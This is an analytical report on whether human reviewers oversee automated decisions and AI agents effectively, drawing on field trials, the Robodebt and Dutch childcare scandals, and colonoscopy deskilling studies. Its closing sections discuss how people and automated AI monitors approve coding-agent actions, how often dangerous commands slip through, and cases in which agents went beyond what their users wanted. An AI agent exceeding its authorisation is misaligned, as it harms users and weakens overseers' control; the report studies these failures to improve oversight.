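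Introducing the tool changed the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still see the family's correct history in the county's records. If the tool had overlooked three earlier reports, its score would look strangely low to a worker who had those reports open on the screen. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that workers drew on their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation despite low scores.

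In the study, a score was wrong if it differed from the one the tool would have shown with correct inputs. This doesn't reveal whether the child was in danger, or whether the workers would have noticed bad predictions from a tool that was working as designed. Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. Still, the heart-sound physicians had no such advantage, and the comparison suggests the same person might be a poor check in one job and a useful one in another.

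*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial that examined what happens to the children. At a US child protection agency, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers.

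Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and the agency did not investigate more families overall. Families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, so the teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their meetings suggest they spent more of the discussion on things the algorithm didn't cover, such as a recent change in the household. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

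Grimon and Mills also calculated that the teams with the score would have outperformed the score alone. They couldn't test this directly, because letting an algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical there. The trial therefore gives good evidence that a machine can help people, but weaker evidence that people improved on the machine. Even so, their calculation is hard to reconcile with the claim that human discretion mostly adds noise, as it appeared to do among the bail judges.

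### Where people catch errors

The most convincing difference between these settings is whether the person has independent information. The hotline workers had the family's records and an account of what the caller had said. The heart-sound physicians had only the recording the machine had, so when they disagreed with it, they had no other evidence of who was right. In the chest X-ray experiment, the patient's history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

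Extra information isn't enough by itself, however. Most of the bail judges did worse than their scoring tool, even though they had information it lacked. The kind of information may explain the difference. A record of three earlier reports shows that a score based on none is mistaken, whereas an impression that a defendant seems unstable is much weaker evidence, and a judge can easily give it too much weight. People appear to be better at catching a machine's factual errors than at improving on its forecasts.

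In the benefits office, a reviewer can catch an income the system misread by checking the payslip in the file. If the system estimates the risk of fraud from thousands of old claims, the reviewer has no document to check the estimate against. Laws such as the AI Act treat both as high-risk systems that need effective oversight, but a reviewer is likely to protect applicants much better in the first case.

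The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. The Allegheny workers overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor, perhaps because a child's safety was at stake. Staff who process parking permits may not be as motivated.

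Expertise probably helps, though the evidence is mixed. It more than doubled the hit rate in the mammography study and reduced reliance on AI among the pathologists, but made no difference among the heart-sound physicians, few of whom were very experienced. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may behave differently with a hypothetical call than with a real allegation of abuse. This could bias laboratory results in either direction, because participants may care less about the outcome but also don't face a backlog or a manager who dislikes overrides.

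### A field trial that would settle the question

None of these studies measured the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of officials making real decisions over a long period. For decisions with a right answer, part of this measurement is surprisingly easy. Accepting a recommendation has the same result as having no reviewer, so review changes the number of errors only through overrides. An office that records every recommendation before the reviewer acts can have independent investigators examine the overrides and count how many were right.

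In the original example, reviewers override 49 of 1,000 recommendations a day, correcting 30 errors and introducing 19. About 150 overrides, or three days' work, would usually be enough to distinguish that split from an even one. The office would need more if its reviewers differed a lot from one another. To learn the hit rate, it would also have to investigate a sample of accepted recommendations or plant errors.

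This would show whether the current reviewers do more good than harm, but not whether another arrangement would be better. For that, several benefits offices could randomly assign their reviewers to three groups:

| Group | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The system's recommendation together with the file |
| Decision first | The recommendation only after recording a decision, which the reviewer may then change |
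| No recommendation | The file alone |

The system would produce a recommendation for every file, but nobody would see those for the third group until the trial was over. The researchers could then work out how the system would have performed alone without letting it decide any applicant's case. This avoids the legal obstacle that Grimon and Mills faced, though it wouldn't work for bail or child protection, where nobody can establish afterwards what the right decision was.

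Randomising reviewers would be better than randomising files, because someone who has just seen twenty good recommendations may approach the next file differently, even if it has no recommendation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which covers trials where people use an algorithm many times, lists several alternatives. One is a stepped-wedge design, in which offices switch from the old arrangement to the new one on randomly chosen dates.

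The investigators should not know what the system or the reviewer decided, since that could influence them too. They would check every file where the two disagreed and a random sample of the rest, calling employers and landlords if necessary. They would count wrong refusals separately from wrong payments and report both for different groups of applicants, so that the trial measured fairness as well as accuracy. In a random half of the files, the reviewer would also phone the applicant. If people are useful because they have independent information, the hit rate should rise most in that half.

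If the recommendations alone contained fewer errors than the decisions of any group, routine review of such claims would be hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. If reviewers who saw the recommendations made fewer errors than both the system alone and the reviewers without it, supporters of well-designed oversight would have the field evidence they now lack. If the reviewers who never saw a recommendation made the fewest errors, the office should stop using the system, as Green's proposal would require.

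## Why oversight weakens over time in organisations

A field trial of human oversight would follow reviewers for months, but a benefits office may keep its automated system for ten years. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong recommendations in the first year may catch far fewer in the fifth. The argument for expecting this decline is older than modern AI and was made about automation in factories and cockpits.

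### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants that run themselves until something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

She argued that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be skilled. She also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through practice with feedback, which classroom lessons can't replace. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

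Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also anticipated Green's objection that organisations ask staff to check a machine that outperforms them.

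Not all of this applies to office work. A benefits reviewer handles a file every few minutes, which is less monotonous than watching a dial, and can usually spend an hour on a difficult claim without risking an accident. The points about unused knowledge and later generations apply much better.

### How a good check could decay

Suppose each reviewer in the benefits office at first reads 100 files a day and catches three of the five wrong recommendations among them. Then the provider improves the system, and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. A reviewer now sees one wrong recommendation every two days, among 199 right ones. Careful reading that turns up nothing for days feels like wasted effort, so the reviewer starts to skim. Nothing corrects the habit, because a missed error looks just like a correct recommendation unless the applicant complains.

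Managers also notice that little happens. They cut the team to five and set each reviewer a target of 200 files a day, which leaves 2.1 minutes per file. An approval needs no explanation, but if an override takes 12 minutes to justify in writing, a reviewer who makes one falls almost six files behind.

Reviewers stop assessing claims from scratch, and new colleagues never learn how. If 15% of the staff leave each year, 44% of the original reviewers remain after five years and 20% after ten.

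Finally, someone discovers a serious fault and wants to switch the system off. Without it, each claim takes 12 minutes, so 1,000 claims a day would need about 29 people. The office has five, and perhaps two of them have ever processed claims manually. The "stop" button that the AI Act requires is of little use if pressing it stops all rent payments.

Bainbridge's paper supports the steps about attention and skill. Managers set caseloads, targets and paperwork, and could change them much faster than they could rebuild a lost skill. The decline isn't inevitable, since reviewers may learn over the years where a particular system tends to fail and get better at catching its errors.

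### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures, so the system spread the year's income evenly across all fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the system would treat part of their benefits as a debt.

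Officials had used averaging before, but rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the lawyers' journal LSJ. It then became routine, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week. Information Age reported that the government had taken people out of the process and could raise as many debts in a week as it had usually raised in a year. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* page, the government claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people, and a royal commission, a high-level public inquiry, found that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

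IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's July 2023 conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Robodebt clearly shows two of the steps in the invented office, rising volume and pressure for speed. The department removed most of the checking at the start, so the case doesn't show a slow decline in oversight.

Policy choices explain most of what went wrong. People decided to accept an average as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove it. Extracts in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) describe a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, and public servants who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. In *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), a press release from the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, director Anton van den Hengel argued that the scheme involved no AI, only "ordinary human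 decision-making applied at scale".

He is right that AI was not to blame, but the scale mattered a great deal. Officials who had to phone each employer could not have raised 20,000 debts a week, and would soon have learned how often the averages were wrong. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of loss more generally. When machines replace frontline staff, nobody can use common sense on an unusual case, and auditors can't ask for the reasons behind a decision as they could with a clerk.

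### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

In 2014, Poland began using an algorithm to sort job seekers into three profiles. Advisers still interviewed people and entered their answers into a computer. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. About 33% of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that this excluded them from most employment programmes and that they had no right of appeal.

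Advisers overrode the system in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the advisers corrected fewer than 12% of the errors, even if every override was justified. Nobody knows the real error rate, and it would be hard to measure because experts may disagree about which profile suits someone.

The clearest step in the weakening of oversight at these job centres was that overriding an automated decision became harder than approving it. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, on top of the pressure from some local managers. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the job centres, looks beyond advisers' psychology and identifies four kinds of influence on their oversight: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

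Panoptykon published its figure about a year after the system started, so oversight was weak almost from the beginning and years of routine can't explain it. Much of the harm also came from policy, since the government decided what each profile entitled people to and gave them no way to appeal. The government agreed to scrap the system by December 2019 after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

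### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk of error or fraud. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine that draws on reporting by Amnesty International and Politico, says the algorithm treated low income and dual nationality as risk factors. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove many into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care.

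According to Amnesty's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, an official checked the high-scoring claims by hand but was not told why they had scored high. Without a particular fact to verify, an official who expects to find fraud may treat a missing signature as evidence of it. Oversight failed here because the reviewer lacked information, and there is little sign that reviewers had once been good at this and lost the skill.

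The enforcement that followed was mainly a policy choice. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if only a small part was in doubt. The tax authority read the law this way, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament, officials and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". Investigators had also selected many families without the algorithm, by targeting whole childcare agencies.

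An accurate risk score would have spared some families an investigation, but a reviewer who correctly applied the repayment rule would still have ruined people over small mistakes.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match an approved list. A company doctor then signs the denials. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

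A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches of about 50 without opening the files, so the 1.2-second average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each patient's file for that long.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and was used to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care. This last point is fair, but a patient may still be billed several hundred dollars.

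Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped denials in very large numbers, using a process that made it quicker to deny a batch of claims than to open one file. The company chose this design, and software that matches codes could just as easily have sent the doctors fewer cases. It probably helped the process last that few patients appealed. According to the reporters, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal denials of one test it planned to add to the list.

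In the cases covered by the four investigations, human checks were weak or missing from an early stage, mostly because someone wanted savings or speed. None of the investigations documented a good check that gradually got worse. The cases therefore support the claim that organisations undermine oversight, but they provide little evidence on whether routine alone would do so.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

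The most direct evidence that people lose skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

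Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021, a trial switched it on or off according to the date. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool's introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

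If a benefits office's hit rate fell in the same proportion, by about a fifth, the original ten reviewers would catch about 24 of the 50 daily errors instead of 30. They would still introduce 19 errors, so their work would remove about 5 errors a day instead of 11. A moderate loss of skill can therefore wipe out more than half the benefit of review. (Finding growths in a bowel and finding mistakes in a file are different skills, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

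The study has serious limits, most of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. It had no comparison group of doctors whose centres never introduced AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates may have fallen because the doctors were busier or saw patients with fewer adenomas. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those starting rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

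Three months also seems a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may still have been able to find the adenomas but have looked less carefully once they were used to the tool's help. Budzyń and colleagues mention lower motivation and focus as possible causes, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish study and a Norwegian trial with a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted all polyps of at least 5 mm, whether or not the polyps were adenomas, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

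| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, neither group's detection rate without AI changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Even if it does, oversight could still suffer, because reviewers have to check a system while they are using it.

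The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. With only six experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall in their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden a decline.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' detection when they worked without AI, and those who were already good at it improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the tool's developers were on the research team. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without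 it, but it compared only six people.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, which does not include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish finding as an early signal from a single study. That description is still reasonable. The later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, at least in this task. They are weaker evidence about work in which people stop practising altogether, because all these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A benefits reviewer who only reads recommendations is closer to the operator Bainbridge had in mind.

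### Keeping the skill and the check

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Doctors have made a similar proposal in a letter about the Polish study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular "AI-off" practice and separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. It argues that practising one task less to spend the time on another isn't necessarily harmful, but becomes unsafe when an organisation fails to keep the skills it needs for times when the machine is absent or wrong.

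The benefits office could give its original ten reviewers 50 of the 1,000 daily files without a recommendation. Each would assess five claims a day from scratch. At 12 minutes per claim instead of 4.2, this would take an extra six and a half hours a day across the team, or about 9% of its time.

Unaided work alone may not preserve reviewers' skills. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than the 5% in this example, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall was real, doing some examinations without AI did not prevent it. One possible reason is that nobody told the doctors which adenomas they had missed. Bainbridge's point about feedback suggests that the office should check some of the unaided decisions and show reviewers their mistakes within days.

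Planted errors would also provide feedback and make errors less rare. Bainbridge warned that if engineers make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting it. The office can reduce this risk by revealing afterwards which files were tests, so that nobody blames the system for an error it didn't make.

She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Training budgets tend to shrink as systems improve. An office whose system is wrong in 0.5% of cases will find it hard to defend a training budget set when the error rate was 5%. One solution is to set the conditions before launch, such as by promising to reduce caseloads if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors. The office could also switch the system off for a day each year to find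 out how many claims its staff can still decide.

Such measures depend on managers wanting to know the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff about new programmes and better ways for them to give feedback. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Unaided practice has the same weakness, because it could keep a Polish adviser's judgement sharp but would not give the adviser permission to use it.

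### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether oversight lasts, researchers would have to follow the same offices for at least five years, long enough for many of the original staff to leave. A stepped-wedge design, in which offices start using the system on randomly assigned dates, would let them separate the system's effects from those of new laws or a recession. Each office would record its reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate, how accurately they decide without the system, how many files each person handles and how long they spend on each file.

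Testing reviewers with planted errors would take a modest amount of staff time. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50% between two years, an office would need about 390 planted errors in each year, or fewer than two per working day. Reviewing them would take one person about four days per year, plus preparation time. The planted errors would also have to stay equally difficult, because otherwise the hit rate might fall only because the test had become harder.

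The combination of measurements matters more than the hit rate alone, because different causes need different remedies:

| What the records show | Most likely cause | What the office should try |
|---|---|---|
| The hit rate falls, but unaided decisions stay accurate | Reviewers can still judge claims but no longer look closely, or are afraid to override | Planted errors with feedback, and protection for overrides |
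| The hit rate and unaided accuracy both fall | Reviewers are losing the skill | More unaided work, with checked results |
| The hit rate falls only where caseloads have grown | Reviewers lack time | Fewer files per person |
| Long-serving reviewers do well, but new ones do badly | New staff never learned to decide claims | Training on claims without the system |

If reviewers kept catching the same share of the system's errors wherever caseloads stayed level, the decline in oversight would be largely a management problem, and supporters of well-designed oversight would have a strong answer to their critics. If that share fell even in offices where reviewers had enough time, feedback and practice deciding cases without the system, a law that relies on reviewers would need to treat their approval as a safeguard that is effective only for a limited time.

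## Whether people can oversee AI agents at scale

The benefits reviewers described so far check one recommendation per application. An AI agent that handled whole claims would give them far more to check. For each claim, it might read the form, ask the employer for a payslip, update the applicant's record, write to the landlord and schedule the payment. If each claim took 40 actions, 1,000 claims a day would produce 40,000 actions. The ten reviewers have 4,200 minutes a day between them, which would allow 6.3 seconds per action, too little time to read the letter to the landlord.

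### How an agent differs from a system that scores one case

An agent's actions build on one another. If it matches an applicant to the wrong person in the tax records, it may then ask the wrong employer for a payslip, enter the wrong income and refuse the claim. Every later action is correct given what the applicant's record contains, so a reviewer who compares the refusal with that record will find that the two agree.

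An agent can also cause harm before the final decision. When a system only recommends, a reviewer can reject a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant. But if an agent has already written to the applicant's landlord that she lost her job, the landlord will still know this after a reviewer corrects the decision.

Reviewers also often know only what is in the agent's own log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One participant had it order a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. On a harder task, comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

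The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final answers were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. These studies are very small, but the result resembles the finding that explanations can make wrong recommendations more persuasive.

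Even an accurate log may leave out what a reviewer needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines one agent that is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another that is allowed to message a trading desk. An ordinary log shows that both actions happened but not whether information from the documents passed into the message. The benefits office would have the same problem if one agent read medical letters and another wrote to landlords. Janssen argues that the record must label the sensitive data and trace where it went. He has planned an experiment to test this with expert panels but has not reported results.

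### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in another third, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the rest. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

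Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

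A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, people overseeing a good agent may not stay careful, because they would see many correct results between failures.

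These people had one task at a time and could take as long as they liked. A benefits reviewer with 6.3 seconds per action would probably do much worse.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and use agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. Users have to grant permissions, check results and anticipate harm while trying to do their own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Users get tired of approving requests and stop paying attention. They also lose the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge described in factories.

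The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. If a tired user skims a plan and approves it, the approval counts as a success, and training may then favour plans that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The evidence for lost skill is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think. For example, the agent could ask what assumption an approval depends on, or require a check before an action with serious consequences. It could also present related actions together. Organisations that use agents should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them practise without AI, plant errors, and bar anyone who benefits from an output from approving it.

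Most of this matches the advice for overseeing single decisions well. Reviewing actions in batches looks especially useful for overseeing agents because the reviewer can compare the payslip, the record and the letter. The evidence is weaker for having people record their own view first, which didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Monitoring how carefully reviewers work is also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. Nearly all of these remedies take time, so they may improve oversight while reducing the number of actions each person can oversee.

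One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise a series of actions while the agent is working. The programming experiment gives them some support, since frequent users of agents were no better at catching defects.

### What developers' approval figures show

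Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience.

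Like a high agreement rate in the benefits office, an approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people are careless, since almost all the requests may be harmless. Switching approval off can also be sensible, such as when the agent works on a copy that nobody needs. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't agree with everything. They may reject plans more often because a plan is easier to understand than a single command, or because they want the work done differently.

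The same company also ran a more informative, controlled test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop may reflect people tiring of approving requests, though testers who worked carefully may also have got through fewer of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

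*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how common such failures are, since people rarely report an agent that worked properly.

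### Approving actions one at a time

If the benefits office's reviewers had to approve every action, they would have 6.3 seconds for each, and their oversight would be a formality. The office could instead require approval only for the action in each claim that grants or refuses the benefit. The reviewers would again have 4.2 minutes for each approval, but they would not see the letter to the landlord until after it went out.

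It is also hard to tell from a request whether an action is consequential. "Update record 4471" might correct a misspelt street or change the bank account that receives the rent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make an action's consequences clearer and show whether the action can be reversed. It also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of preference, because it may result from fatigue.

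### Setting limits in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that much of human oversight should happen before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a full calendar. After a week it has turned away mostly students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but approving the refusals one by one would not have revealed it.

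The paper calls the instructions that a person sets in advance a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which might look like this at the benefits office:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Decide claims correctly, and deal first with people who may lose their home |
| Limits on authority | Request payslips, but never change bank details or contact a landlord without consent |
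| Considerations | A missing document may mean that the applicant is ill, not dishonest |
| Reasons to hand over to a person | The applicant mentions eviction, or refusals of self-employed people double in a week |

The agent then works within the agenda, and people inspect the results and revise the agenda. Some of the limits should be technical. If the agent has no access to the bank details, the office needn't rely on it to follow the instruction. Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, and they reserve live intervention for cases the agent hands over.

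This saves a lot of human attention, but it can fail at any stage. The office may forget to mention students on placements, the software may not turn an instruction into something the agent follows, the agent may act against the instruction, or nobody may read the results. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an impressive agenda could also give a false sense of control. They say organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on the framework if developers can't build agents that meet its technical demands.

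The paper is a work of philosophy and doesn't test whether such agendas prevent harm. It deals with one person supervising agents, and says that extending the analysis to an institution would take further work. In an institution such as a benefits office, managers write the rules, lawyers interpret them and reviewers see the results, so the person who notices a bad pattern may have no power to change the agenda.

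### Reviewing a sample afterwards

An office can also let the agent act and examine some of its actions later. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The chance that a random sample of *n* actions contains at least one harmful action is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one harmful action. People often expect the chance to be close to 100%, but it is lower because some samples contain two or three harmful actions and others contain none. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

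Finding a harmful action in the sample also requires the reviewer to recognise it. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the harmful actions they read, about the same share as in the programming experiment, they need samples two and a half times as large:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Sample for a 95% chance, if reviewers recognise all of them | Sample if reviewers recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|
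| 1 in 100 | 300 | 750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 |

The benefits office's ten reviewers could examine 3,000 actions a day if they spent 1.4 minutes on each. If 40 of the day's 40,000 actions were harmful, the reviewers' sample would contain three of them on average, and the other 37 would go unseen. If the reviewers could reliably recognise harm and found none, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, which still allows almost 40 harmful actions a day.

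The reviewers would also see more if they read whole claims instead of scattered actions, since a letter may look harmless until they compare it with the file. Reading 75 claims would also cover 3,000 actions. If the 40 harmful actions fall in 40 different claims, the sample will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if all 40 fall in a single claim, the chance of sampling that claim is only 7.5%.

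Finding a harmful action afterwards doesn't undo it. The office can restore a deleted record from a backup and pay money it owes, though the applicant may have borrowed at high interest in the meantime. If the agent sent a woman's new address to the violent partner she had left, the office can't make the address secret again. Sampling is therefore a reasonable main safeguard for actions that the office can reverse quickly and cheaply. For other actions, sampling can help the office prevent similar harm in the future.

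### Having another AI check first

Developers increasingly let a second AI system approve an agent's actions. One reason is that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows what people can thoroughly oversee (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a restricted part of the computer, and the second system examines any action that would reach outside that part.

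In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the restricted area and the second system reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and the other three went to a person. Without the second system, all 720 would have gone to a person. The coding company Cursor uses a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption.

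Interrupting people less often is good only if the automatic check catches harmful actions. OpenAI's system stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. In the test with 1,053 testers, where the dangerous commands were obvious, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of them. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share to just 89.6%.

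The checks perform worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far, and an early version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the check.

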